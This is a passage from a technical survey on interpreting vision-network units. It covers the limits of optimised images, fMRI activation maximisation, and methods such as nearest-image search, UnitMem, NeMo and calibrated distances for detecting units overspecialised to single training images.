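However, how much an optimised image reveals depends on the constraint. In the example, each pixel has its own upper limit, so gradient ascent raises both pixels to their limits, even though one barely matters to the unit. If the image instead has a fixed norm of 1, as in the work of Erhan and colleagues, the best image is proportional to the weights, about (0.99, 0.11) for f and (0.11, 0.99) for g. The two images then differ and show which pixel matters to each unit. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could have this effect for linear functions. The units of a deep network are not linear, so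 a fixed norm does not solve the problem for them.

The main reply to the theorem is that it concerns the worst case, proving that misleading units are possible but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues agree that this is an open question, although they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. Determining how common such units are would require knowing which functions networks tend to learn from realistic data, which no current theory can predict.

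People in the tests predicted responses better than chance, which is some evidence that the units of trained networks are not as misleading as the theorem allows. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a viewer to be right about a particular unit. But viewers have no general way of knowing in advance which units those will be.

The theorem also cannot explain why photographs did better than optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues note that the same argument applies to top-activating photographs, because two units could respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and still respond very differently to others.

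The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and the researchers tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. They started gradient ascent from top-activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. A linear unit's gradient would not change direction at all. People had done better on units whose gradient changed less during the first few steps, with a correlation of −0.36. A second measure, based on how far the whole path departed from a straight line, showed no relation to people's performance, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

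Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploration, where a picture suggests what a unit might do, but not for confirming the suggestion. They also advise using it alongside other methods, including photographs from the dataset. Their advice is stricter for outside auditors, because someone with access to a network can change its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

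### Optimised images shown to real brains

Some of the strongest support for optimised images comes from neuroscience. Researchers cannot compute gradients through a brain, so they train a model to predict the brain's responses and optimise images on the model. They then show the images to a subject and measure the brain's actual responses. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) reports that Bashivan and colleagues used this approach in 2019 to drive the activity of cells in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain.

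Shinkle and Lescroart did the same with people. They passed film clips through Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, and collected about 78,000 activations per frame from across the network. They trained a linear model on these activations to predict the functional MRI responses of people who had watched the clips. Functional MRI gives one measurement for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. They then ran activation maximisation through the network and the linear model together, with random transformations and the Fourier basis as regularisers.

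The images for voxels in regions known to respond to faces contained eyes and mouths, and those for voxels in scene regions contained what looked like buildings and streets. In an early visual area, where each voxel responds to one part of the field of view, the images had high-contrast patches in the expected places.

The researchers next optimised images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in the scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. When the researchers made images from the average of four people's models and showed them to four other people, the difference was significant in three of the five regions.

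These results rule out the worry that the optimised images merely exploited peculiarities of the model, as adversarial noise does, because a brain would have no reason to respond selectively to such images. It is also encouraging that, in this case, the optimised images led to the same conclusions as the ordinary pictures neuroscientists had used to discover the face and scene regions.

The scanner experiments test something different from the tests with InceptionV1. In an artificial network, we can confirm that an optimised image excites its unit by reading the activation directly. It is uncertain whether a person who looks at the image can predict the unit's response to a photograph, and Shinkle and Lescroart did not ask anyone to make such predictions. They compared the images for each region with images for other regions, not with photographs, and judged the content of the images by eye,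 already knowing what most of the regions respond to.

Images for less familiar parts of the brain are a better test of prediction. Near one of the scene regions, Shinkle and Lescroart found voxels whose images looked like upright bodies, although nobody had reported a body-selective area there. They treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments. Researchers could check whether the optimised images predicted the response correctly by measuring those voxels while people look at ordinary photographs of bodies and other things.

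## How can the nearest training image reveal an overspecialised feature?

A clear optimised image of a daisy may come from a unit that has become specialised to a single training photograph. One way to look for such units is to check whether any training image matches the optimised image far better than the rest.

### What makes a feature overspecialised

An *overspecialised feature* responds strongly to one or a few training images and their near-copies, and weakly to new examples of the same kind.

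A feature can be very selective without being overspecialised. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (2017), Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues found units in the convnet VGG-M that respond mainly to one class, such as digital clocks or ladybirds. A ladybird unit ignores most photographs, but it generalises if it responds to ladybirds outside the training set.

The feature may also detect something rare. If the training set contains only three photographs of a certain orchid, a unit that detects the orchid will respond strongly to very few training images. The unit still generalises if a new photograph of the orchid activates it.

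Some features include part of an object's usual surroundings. In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised images for the class "dumbbell". The images showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, the network had learned from many photographs to treat the arm as part of the object, and a new photograph of a weightlifter should excite the unit too. Comparing the optimised images with the nearest training images could test this guess. The feature includes context if the arms resemble those in many photographs, but it may be overspecialised if the optimised images reproduce the pose and background of one photograph.

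| Feature | Training images that excite the unit strongly | New images that excite it strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Selective but general | Many ladybirds | Most ladybirds |
| Rare but real | The three photographs of the orchid | Most photographs of the orchid |
| Includes context | Many dumbbells with an arm | Dumbbells with an arm, but fewer without |
| Overspecialised | One daisy photograph and its near-copies | Hardly any daisies |

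### What a single close match suggests

When activation maximisation starts from random noise and uses no learned prior, any resemblance to a particular photograph must come mostly from the network's weights. A unit could have learned petals around a yellow centre from hundreds of daisy photographs. But if the optimised image also shows a torn petal in front of a fence post, and only one training photograph contains that combination, the weights have probably kept details of that photograph.

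A feature may be overspecialised if its optimised image matches the nearest training image much better than it matches the second, third and later ones. Finding a nearest image means little by itself, because every optimised image has one.

Even a match that stands out is only a reason to investigate further. Suppose that 100 of a network's 10,000 units are overspecialised, and that 80 of them have a match that stands out, but so do 2% of the other 9,900 by chance. That gives 80 correct results and 198 false alarms, so only about 29% of the flagged units would be overspecialised.

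### Near in appearance or high in activation

"Nearest" can mean two things here. The nearest training image in appearance is the one with the smallest distance d to the optimised image x*:

argmin_i d(x*, xᵢ)

One can also rank the training images xᵢ by the unit's activation a and take the highest:

argmax_i a(xᵢ)

The activation ranking, which doesn't use the optimised image, shows whether one photograph excites the unit far more than the others, but not what in the photograph excites it. The distance shows whether the optimised image reproduces a photograph, but a photograph can look similar overall and still lack the detail that excites the unit. The evidence for an overspecialised feature is therefore stronger when the same photograph produces the highest activation and is nearest to the optimised image. If one photograph leads the activation ranking by a wide margin but looks nothing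 like the optimised image, the search may have reached a different activation peak, or the unit may respond to a small part of the photograph.

### A procedure for testing a unit

1. Optimise several images for the unit from different random starts. Avoid a learned prior, because a generator trained on the same photographs could supply the matching details itself.
2. Find the training images closest to each optimised image. Allow for shifts and crops, since the position of a pattern in an optimised image is often arbitrary.
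3. Separately, rank all the training images by the unit's activation.
4. Group near-copies and count each group as one image.
5. In each list, compare the first image with those that follow.
6. Repeat the search and the ranking with held-out images.
7. If one training image still stands out, alter it and measure the activation again, or retrain the network without it.

It helps to use more than one distance in step 2. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) reports that two common measures gave very different results and combines them to find as many copied images as possible.

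Step 4 prevents duplicate images from hiding the gap. If the training set contains the same daisy photograph twice, the top three activations might be 9.8, 9.8 and 3.1, with no gap between the first and second.

The alterations in step 7 can show what the unit depends on. One might cover the fence post or the flower, or replace the flower with another daisy of the same size. If the activation drops sharply after the replacement, the unit does not respond to daisies in general.

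Retraining gives more direct evidence that the photograph caused the feature, but it takes a lot of compute. A new network may have no unit that corresponds to the old one, even if the training set is unchanged. The test therefore requires training several networks with the photograph and several without it or any of its near-copies, then checking whether units that respond so strongly to it appear only in the first group.

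### Two made-up units

Suppose the optimised images for two units both look like a daisy, and that the activations, after grouping near-copies, are:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Three highest training activations | 9.8, 3.1, 3.0 | 9.8, 9.6, 9.5 |
| Highest held-out activation | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| First divided by second training activation | 3.2 | 1.02 |
| Highest training activation divided by highest held-out one | 3.3 | 1.04 |

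Telling these units apart requires the rest of the ranking, because the optimised images and the single top training image do not distinguish them. Unit B responds about as strongly to a photograph it was never trained on as to its top training image, so it is not tied to that image.

Unit A responds three times as strongly to one training photograph as to any other. Its second-highest training activation, 3.1, is almost the same as its maximum on held-out images, so the other training images activate it no more strongly than new ones do. We would expect this pattern from an overspecialised feature.

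However, unit A might detect a rare flower that is missing from the held-out images, or the photograph might have unusually high contrast. To check, one could collect new photographs of the same flower and adjust them to the same contrast. If they give activations around 9, the feature is rare but real, whereas activations around 3 mean it is overspecialised.

Unit B's result applies only to the top of its ranking. The unit could respond to daisies in general and also to one photograph of a boat, with an activation of 7. Repeating the test for each facet would improve the chance of finding the boat photograph.

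### Where researchers have used the comparison

Researchers have documented this test mainly for images sampled from generative models, which are supposed to produce new pictures, not copies. Published uses on optimised images of features are hard to find. The clearest is in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), which used an image generator as a learned prior. For a sample of optimised images for class units such as "lipstick", the paper retrieved the closest training photograph of the same class, measured by pixels and by the activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. None of the matches suggested copying.

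That check was meant to show that the visualisation method did not reproduce training images, not to identify overspecialised units. It covered only photographs of the target class, so it could have missed a copy of a photograph from another class.

Another experiment in the same work shows why the nearest-image test would be useful. Two networks trained on only 10% and 25% of ImageNet classified all their training images correctly but reached 20.2% and 31.5% accuracy on validation images, compared with 57.4% for the normally trained network. The optimised images for the two overfitted networks were worse but still recognisable, though the generator may have been partly responsible for their clarity. A recognisable image is therefore weak evidence that a network has not overfitted. Networks like these would be good subjects for the nearest-image test, because many of their features are likely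 to be overspecialised.

*Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes displaying the nearest training images as the most common way to detect memorisation in generative models. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) still uses this method, retrieving the five closest training images under each of five measures and checking by eye that none is a near-duplicate. Its check on face photographs covered five generated images, which is enough to detect constant copying but not rare copying.

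Other papers replace the visual check with a rule about the distances d₁ and d₂ to the nearest and second-nearest training images. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) counts an image as memorised if it is much closer to one training image than to all the others, which is the same reasoning as in step 5. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) requires d₁/d₂ < 1/3, while *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) requires 1.82d₁ < d₂, a ratio below about 0.55. An image with distances of 2 and 5 has a ratio of 0.4, so it counts as memorised only under the looser rule. The paper with the looser rule also includes a step that removes near-duplicates from ImageNet, for the reason given above.

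Comparing generated images with held-out images avoids the need to choose a similarity cut-off. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.850 between a generated image and its nearest ImageNet training image, where 1 means identical. The average for held-out photographs was 0.890, so the generated images were less like the training set than new photographs were. But Bai and colleagues found that samples from BigGAN, an earlier image generator, were closer to the training images than a separate test set was. Averages like these can miss a few exact copies among thousands of images.

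The number of reference images also affects the result. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) divides the distance to the nearest training example by the distance to the nearest held-out one, and notes that when the training set is larger, this ratio tends to fall below 1 even for a model that generalises well. With four times as many training examples as held-out ones, a training example is more likely to be the closest by chance. For an optimised image, one can correct for this by using equally large random samples of training and held-out images, as long as the suspected photograph and its near-copies stay in the training sample.

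*On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) argues for measuring how much a model relies on an image's presence in the training set, because distances show only how close a sample is to the data. This supports using the nearest image as an initial clue and retraining without it as the stronger test.

### Steep activation rankings

Rafegas and colleagues plotted each VGG-M unit's activations for the 400 images that excited it most. In each convolutional layer, some units responded almost equally to all 400, while the activations of others dropped steeply after the first few. Related networks gave similar results.

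Unit A would have one of the steepest possible curves, so these plots are a quick way to find candidates. They do not show that any unit was overspecialised, because a detector for a rare object can have the same curve, and the plots do not compare training images with held-out ones.

The same work visualises a unit by taking up to 100 image crops that activate it to at least 70% of its maximum and averaging them, weighted by activation. The more alike the crops are, the sharper the average. For unit A, the cut-off would be 6.9 and only one photograph would pass, so the average would be a sharp copy of it. A sharp picture can therefore mean that a unit responds consistently to many similar images or responds to only one.

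### Features that occur once in the training set

To test whether a network can learn a feature from one image, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, added a 5×5-pixel letter A to the corner of a single training image. They were concerned about privacy, for example if a hospital failed to remove a patient's name from one X-ray.

They trained networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing or small colour photographs. In one test, they added either the letter or a random patch to other images of the same class and compared the probabilities that the network gave to that class:

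score = average of [log P(class | letter) − log P(class | random patch)]

A positive score means the network linked the letter to the class, which it could have learned only from the one marked image. The experiment was repeated for 100 different marked images per dataset. In the strongest case for digits, the average probability was 0.50 with the letter and 0.44 with a random patch. In the strongest case for colour photographs, it was 0.72 with the letter and 0.66 with a random patch.

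The effect was modest even in these cases, and some marked images had negative scores, so the networks had not always memorised the letter. The scores also depended heavily on chance. When Hartley and Tsaftaris retrained the networks with different random seeds, the score for the same marked digit could change from positive to negative.

They also examined the layer before the softmax in a fully connected network trained on digits. One unit was active for the letter but not for random patches. Another was active for both and seemed to respond to anything in that corner. The first unit nearly fits the definition of an overspecialised feature, but it is tied to one detail of a training image rather than the whole image. Ranking the training images by how strongly they activate the unit could reveal the marked image, but a distance computed over the whole picture could easily miss it, since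 the letter covers only 25 of the 784 pixels. The ranking would also show whether ordinary digits activate the unit.

Common precautions against overfitting did not prevent this memorisation. It began early in training, so stopping early did not help. For one convnet, randomly altering the training images raised the average of a related memorisation score from 0.018 to 0.13. Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest that this happened because the alterations gave the network many versions of the marked image, all with the letter and the same label. Both averages leave out images with negative scores, so they overstate how much the networks typically memorised.

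### Scoring every unit in a network

The UnitMem score, from Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, turns an activation ranking into a number:

UnitMem = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's activation for the training image that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all the others. Each image's activation is averaged over ten randomly altered versions of the image. The score is 0 if every image excites the unit equally and 1 if only one image excites it at all.

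Wang and colleagues applied the score mainly to networks trained without labels, which learn to recognise altered versions of the same image. They found high-scoring units in every layer, including the first. Most units in a network trained without labels were more sensitive to single images than to classes, but most units in the later layers of a classifier trained with labels were more sensitive to classes. Overspecialised features may therefore be less common in the later layers of ordinary classifiers, which many published visualisations show.

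But a selective unit that generalises can also score highly. Suppose a set of 1,000 images contains ten ladybirds. A unit with an activation of 9.8 for one image and 0.2 for the rest scores 0.96, and so does a ladybird detector with 9.8 for all ten ladybirds and 0.1 for the other images. Comparing each unit's highest activation with its second highest, as in step 5, would distinguish the two.

Wang and colleagues tested whether general concepts, such as wheels, explained their high scores. They computed the scores on images from all classes, about 30% of which had wheels, and then on vehicles only, nearly all of which did. A wheel detector would respond to almost every vehicle image, so its score should drop in the second case. Some units still had very high scores. Wheels therefore can't explain those units' scores, but a feature that only a few vehicles share, such as an open roof, still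 could.

Better evidence comes from comparing networks trained with and without certain images, which gives each image a memorisation score. Among the 10% of units with the highest UnitMem in the last convolutional layer of a small network, five had the same top image, which also had the highest memorisation score, 0.891. Images that were top for only one unit averaged 0.694. The two measures use different information, so their agreement suggests that UnitMem detects some real memorisation.

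Switching off the 10% of units with the highest UnitMem in the whole network reduced accuracy on one dataset from 70.4% to 49.2%, compared with 56.8% for random units and 62.6% for the lowest-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memorisation helps a network generalise. The result would also make sense if many high-scoring units selectively detected general features, which a classifier needs.

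Stronger random alterations during training lowered UnitMem but strengthened the network's memory of Hartley and Tsaftaris's letter. These results are compatible because strong alterations can make the wheels of two different cars look alike, so that both excite the same unit, whereas no other image contained the letter.

*Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) applies UnitMem to image generators. In a generator that produces images at increasingly fine scales, memorisation became weaker in individual neurons and spread across more of them as the scale increased.

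### Single neurons and copied images in diffusion models

Some evidence that a neuron can be tied to a training image comes from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. For certain prompts, version 1.4 produces almost exact copies of training images whatever random noise it starts from. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) used 500 prompts known to cause memorised output to search for the neurons responsible.

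The NeMo method examines layers through which the prompt influences the image. It first selects neurons with unusually high or low activations for a memorised prompt and switches them off, adding more until the output varies normally with the starting noise. It then switches them back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps in its selection only those that bring back the memorised output.

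The results depended on the kind of copying. For prompts that reproduced a whole training image, a median of four neurons was responsible for the copying. It came from a single neuron for 28 of these prompts and from five or fewer for two thirds. Switching off the identified neurons reduced the similarity between the generated and original images from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 0.80.

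For other prompts, the model reproduced only a template, such as the layout of a product picture, and varied the details. The memory was spread over a median of 21 neurons for these prompts, and over 50 or more for about a third of them.

Even the neurons tied to exact copies were not always specific to one image. Two of them, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, together accounted for 17% of the exactly copied images. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) found more sharing with a different method, which identified largely the same neurons from separate groups of memorised prompts.

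NeMo's neurons also differ from the units in an image classifier because they process the prompt. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that these neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out. Such a neuron may help the network retrieve an image rather than store the image itself.

Later work supports this interpretation. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, switched off the neurons that NeMo had identified, then searched for other inputs that would bring the images back. They used gradients with the network's weights fixed, as in activation maximisation, but changed the numerical representation of the prompt instead of pixels. They counted an image as recovered if at least one of ten attempts closely matched it:

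| Model | Memorised images recovered |
|---|---|
| Original model, original prompts | 98% |
| NeMo's neurons off, original prompts | 20% |
| NeMo's neurons off, optimised inputs | 99% |
| All weights retrained to remove the images, optimised inputs | 2% |

The search could in principle have made the model generate any image, memorised or not. The researchers therefore stopped it after 50 steps, which was enough to recover memorised images but almost no others. Reliably reproducing an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps.

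Kowalczuk and colleagues also reached the same memorised image from 100 random starting points. The resulting inputs produced activations that differed from one another about as much as the activations for 100 different memorised images. The researchers conclude that the memory of an image is not confined to a small set of neurons.

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) nevertheless reports that memorised images produce "spiky" activations, concentrated on a few neurons, while new images produce activations spread more evenly. Both findings can be true if each route to a memorised image uses only a few neurons but different routes use different neurons.

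An image classifier could therefore pass the nearest-image test despite having memorised a photograph, if no single unit is tied to that photograph. For the same reason, switching off a suspicious unit gives limited evidence. If the network stops responding to the photograph, the unit was necessary for that response, but the rest of the network may still contain enough information about the photograph to respond to it in another way.

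## When does the nearest training image mislead?

A search for the nearest training image can miss a feature's dependence on one photograph, or find a close match for a feature that doesn't depend on any single photograph. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from generative models. The same problems arise when visualising single features, and some are worse because optimised images look less like photographs than generated images do.

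### A small shift can hide a match

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences between two images. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, tested how shifting an image affects its nearest neighbour under this measure. They used the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, each 32×32 pixels, and took the top-left 28×28 pixels of each as the reference set. They then moved this window down and to the right, one pixel at a time, and searched for the reference image nearest to each shifted one. The shifted images looked almost the same as the originals, but a shift of two pixels could already change the nearest neighbour. This change is more likely with a larger dataset.

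A search that uses Euclidean pixel distance can choose plain grey over the same pattern shifted by one pixel. For example, shifting the eight-pixel stripe 1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0 by one pixel gives 0,1,0,1,0,1,0,1. Every pixel changes by 1, so the distance is √8 ≈ 2.83. A uniform grey row with the value 0.5 differs from the original stripe by only 0.5 at each pixel, so its distance is √2 ≈ 1.41.

Flipping an image can also make the nearest training image misleading. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, found that Euclidean distance was surprisingly good at matching the pose of aligned faces but failed when a face was flipped.

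### Why optimised images rarely match

An optimised image may repeat a pattern many times, and the extra copies increase its distance from a photograph that contains the pattern once, even if one copy is in the right place. Suppose the photograph contains the row 1,0,0,0,0,0, with one edge, and the optimised image contains 1,0,1,0,1,0. The distance between them is √2 ≈ 1.41, while a uniform grey row of 0.5s is only √1.5 ≈ 1.22 from the optimised image. Grey is again the nearest match, although the optimised image reproduces the photograph's edge exactly.

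Differences in colour also increase the distance between a visualisation and a training image. Wei and colleagues found that images with completely different colours can produce almost the same activations. Gradient ascent may therefore reproduce the shapes in a photograph without its colours, so finding no match is weak evidence that a feature is general.

One way to test whether a search can find a memorised image is to train a unit on a known one. Wang and colleagues checked their UnitMem score this way, by fine-tuning a single unit on one image and then trying to locate the memorisation. To test the nearest-image search, one would also optimise an image for that unit and check whether the search returns the photograph it was trained on. If it doesn't, failing to find matches for other units is weak evidence that no matches exist.

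### Overfitting without copying

Theis and colleagues also point out that a model can overfit without reproducing any training image. For example, it may generate only a small fraction of plausible images. No distance measure will then find a close match, even if it handles shifts and colours well. They conclude that comparison with nearest neighbours can detect only the most obvious forms of overfitting.

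If a unit has become specialised to five photographs, its optimised image may blend them and closely resemble none of them, so comparing it with the nearest training image can also miss the specialisation. Ranking the training images by how strongly they activate the unit is more useful here. The highest activations might be 9.8, 9.7, 9.5, 9.4, 9.2 and 3.0, with the large drop after the fifth photograph rather than after the first, as it would be for a unit specialised to one photograph.

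### Plain images are close to everything

Images wrongly flagged as copies of a training image often have little in them. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about a million images. They used a version of Euclidean distance that averages the squared differences instead of summing them, so that image size does not matter. When they counted every distance below 0.05 as a copy, nearly all the flagged images were blue skies or green landscapes.

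Any two photographs of clear sky have similar pixel values. More generally, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey image differs from any other image by at most 0.5 per pixel, while two detailed images can differ by up to 1. If a unit detects a colour, its optimised image may be nearly uniform and so closely match a photograph of the sky, even if thousands of other photographs excite the unit just as much.

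### Duplicates, rare subjects and learned priors

Near-duplicates in the training data can make a unit look overfitted when it is not. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues distinguish memorisation caused by overfitting from memorisation caused by the data. If an image occurs many times in the source of the training data, even a model that has learned the source correctly will reproduce it. Similarly, a unit might detect a logo printed on thousands of products. Its optimised image may match a training image almost perfectly, but the unit will also respond to the logo in new photographs.

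Duplicates can also hide an overspecialised feature. If the held-out images include a copy of the training photograph, it will excite the unit strongly and make the feature look general. Researchers therefore have to check both sets for near-copies.

When a subject is rare, like the orchid in the earlier example, one training image can also match a feature far better than the others even though the feature generalises. But the network may still have memorised that image. Wang and colleagues found that networks memorise unusual images more strongly than typical ones in every layer.

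Learned priors cause another kind of false alarm, because the resemblance to a training image can come from the prior itself. VITAL has the same risk because it optimises images to resemble the training patches that excite the unit most. As a control, one could use the same prior to optimise images for randomly chosen units. A match is interesting only if it is much closer than the matches for those units.

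### Comparing embeddings instead of pixels

Theis and colleagues suggest using perceptual measures and showing several neighbours. Many later studies compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a separate network produces for each image. They often use SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), a network designed to recognise copies even after small edits. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) and *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) both measure memorisation by how similar a generated image is to its closest training image under SSCD.

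Embeddings can match two images despite a shift that would prevent a pixel match, but they may be unreliable for images unlike those the embedding model was trained on. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) advise using SSCD only with datasets, such as ImageNet, that resemble its training data. Carlini and colleagues found that neither CLIP embeddings nor SSIM, a perceptual measure, reliably identified copies on CIFAR-10.

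This makes some reassuring results less convincing. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) used SSCD to compare generated embryo images with the training set, treating a similarity above 0.85 as a sign of possible memorisation. It checked 50 images for each model and setting, and the results suggested that the models had not memorised their training data. But embryo images are very different from everyday photographs, and the samples were small. If 2% of a model's output were copies, a random sample of 50 would contain none about 36% of the time.

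Optimised images are an even harder case for embeddings. Geirhos and colleagues found that such images and photographs of the same class produce very different activations through most of InceptionV1. The same may be true in the network that computes the embedding, so this comparison needs a planted case too. An embedding can also ignore too many differences between images. If it places all daisies close together, it cannot show whether an optimised image depicts daisies in general or one particular daisy.

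### Calibrating the distance against other neighbours

Carlini and colleagues solved much of the blue-sky problem by asking whether the nearest training image is unusually close compared with the next ones. For a generated image x̂ and its nearest training image x, they computed:

calibrated distance = d(x̂, x) / (α × average distance from x̂ to its n nearest training images)

They set α = 0.5 and n = 50, so a value below 1 means the nearest image is less than half as far away as the 50 nearest are on average. In one example, a picture with a blue sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. A memorised image was slightly further from its match, at 0.07, but almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away. With this method, they found copies of 1,280 training images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

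The table below takes the distances 0.06 and 0.07 from these examples. The other numbers are made up to show how the measure behaves:

| Image | Distance to nearest | Average for 50 nearest | Calibrated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 0.06 | 0.065 | 1.85 |
| Memorised image | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Memorised image with the wrong colours | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1.82 |
| Memorised image with 50 copies in the training set | 0.07 | 0.07 | 2.00 |

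The third row shows why calibration may fail for optimised images. If the wrong colours alone put the image 0.4 from every photograph, and this error is unrelated to the other differences, the squared distances add. The nearest distance becomes √(0.07² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41 and the average √(0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.45, so the match no longer stands out. Converting both images to greyscale could help if colour is not part of the feature.

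In the fourth row, all 50 neighbours are copies of the same photograph, so the calibrated distance is 2 no matter how good the match is. This can happen in practice, as with the model in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, which was trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 of the images duplicated 50 times each. Grouping near-copies before computing the average avoids the problem.

Calibration does not remove every false alarm. Kriplani and colleagues generated 5,000 images with diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and inspected the ten with the lowest calibrated distances. Most were blurry and nearly uniform in colour, without any detail specific to their nearest training image. Comparing the images patch by patch did not solve the problem.

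Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, nevertheless recommend the calibrated distance, after using it on 100,000 images from each of 41 generators. They accept that it takes a lot of labour and tuning. Their recommendation still makes sense despite the false alarms if people use the distance only to select candidates and then inspect the closest matches by eye. They add that their search could have missed images that combine pieces of several training photographs.

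Ross and colleagues compared the calibrated distance with SSCD on 50,000 images from each of two generators trained on CIFAR-10. They took the 250 closest matches under each measure for one generator and the 300 closest for the other. The two measures selected almost entirely different images, as the combined lists contained just under 500 images for the first generator and just under 600 for the second. The researchers labelled these candidates by hand. Both measures missed many copies. For one generator, all the partial copies the researchers identified came from the SSCD list. These images reproduced something from a training image without matching it exactly.

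### Comparing training images with held-out images

A held-out baseline shows how close a match one should expect without memorisation. In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams (2021) compute a ratio for each training image xᵢ:

ρᵢ = (distance from xᵢ to the nearest held-out image) / (distance from xᵢ to the nearest generated image)

The held-out and generated sets are the same size. If the distances are 6 and 4, for example, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests memorisation, because the model has produced something closer to xᵢ than a new photograph is. But the ratio for a single image varies a lot depending on which images happen to be in the two sets.

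This ratio does not work well for features. If optimised images replace the generated ones, their strange colours and repeated patterns will usually push the ratio below 1, even for an overspecialised feature. A fairer comparison measures the distances from the same optimised image to the training images and to the held-out ones, because its strangeness then affects both.

Webster and colleagues reverse the search. For each real photograph, they adjust the generator's input until its output is as close to the photograph as possible, then compare the errors for training and held-out photographs:

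gap = (median held-out error − median training error) / median held-out error

Reconstruction errors on training and held-out images barely differed for two GANs (generators trained to fool a second network) that had learned from 26,000 face photographs. For generators trained to reconstruct particular photographs, the difference was large with 128 or 1,024 training images and had almost disappeared with 8,192. Comparing the images by their activations in another network, VGG, did not improve the reconstructions and sometimes made them worse. The closest equivalent for a feature is to compare a unit's activations on training and held-out images.

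Held-out images can also show whether a measure detects memorisation at all. Stein and colleagues recomputed two automatic memorisation scores after replacing the training set with a test set that the models had never seen. The results hardly changed, so something other than memorisation must have dominated the scores. The same check would work for the nearest-image test. If searching held-out images flags as many units as searching training images, the test's matches are not evidence of memorisation.

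### Leaving the image out of training

The most direct approach is to measure what changes when an image is absent from training. Van den Burg and Williams define a memorisation score for generative models that assign a probability to each image:

Mᵢ = log P(xᵢ | all training images) − log P(xᵢ | all training images except xᵢ)

A score of 0 means that including the image made no difference to its probability, while a score of 10 means that including it made the image e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable.

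Retraining a model for every image would take far too much computation, so van den Burg and Williams divide the data into ten parts, train ten models that each leave out a different part, and repeat this with ten random divisions. They use the resulting 100 models to score every image.

On a dataset of 162,770 face photographs, van den Burg and Williams found no strong correlation between the memorisation score and the distance ratio ρ, which measures closeness rather than how much the model relies on the image. Highly memorised images did not always look unusual, so picking out strange photographs by eye would miss some of them.

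Duplicates cause problems even for this method. When Carlini and colleagues tried to detect whether particular images had been in a model's training set, the hardest cases were all duplicates, because an identical copy could remain in the set after one was left out.

An ordinary classifier does not assign probabilities to images, and a retrained network may have no unit that corresponds to the one under study. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring a whole layer. They train one network with an image and another without it, then feed each network two randomly altered versions of the image. If the layer's outputs for these versions differ by d_with in the first network and d_without in the second, the score is:

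(d_without − d_with) / (d_without + d_with)

For example, if the difference is 0.2 after training with the image and 0.6 after training without it, the score is 0.5. A positive score means that training on the image made the layer's responses to altered versions of it more similar.

In a small network trained without labels on CIFAR-10, the average memorisation score for 100 random images rose from 0.091 in the first layer to 0.308 in the eighth. Part of this increase accumulates from layer to layer, since each layer receives the outputs of the one below. For the 50 most memorised images, the score rose from 0.144 to 0.817. The score can show that a layer has memorised a photograph but not which unit is responsible, so finding candidate units still requires the activation rankings.

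### Marking each training image at random

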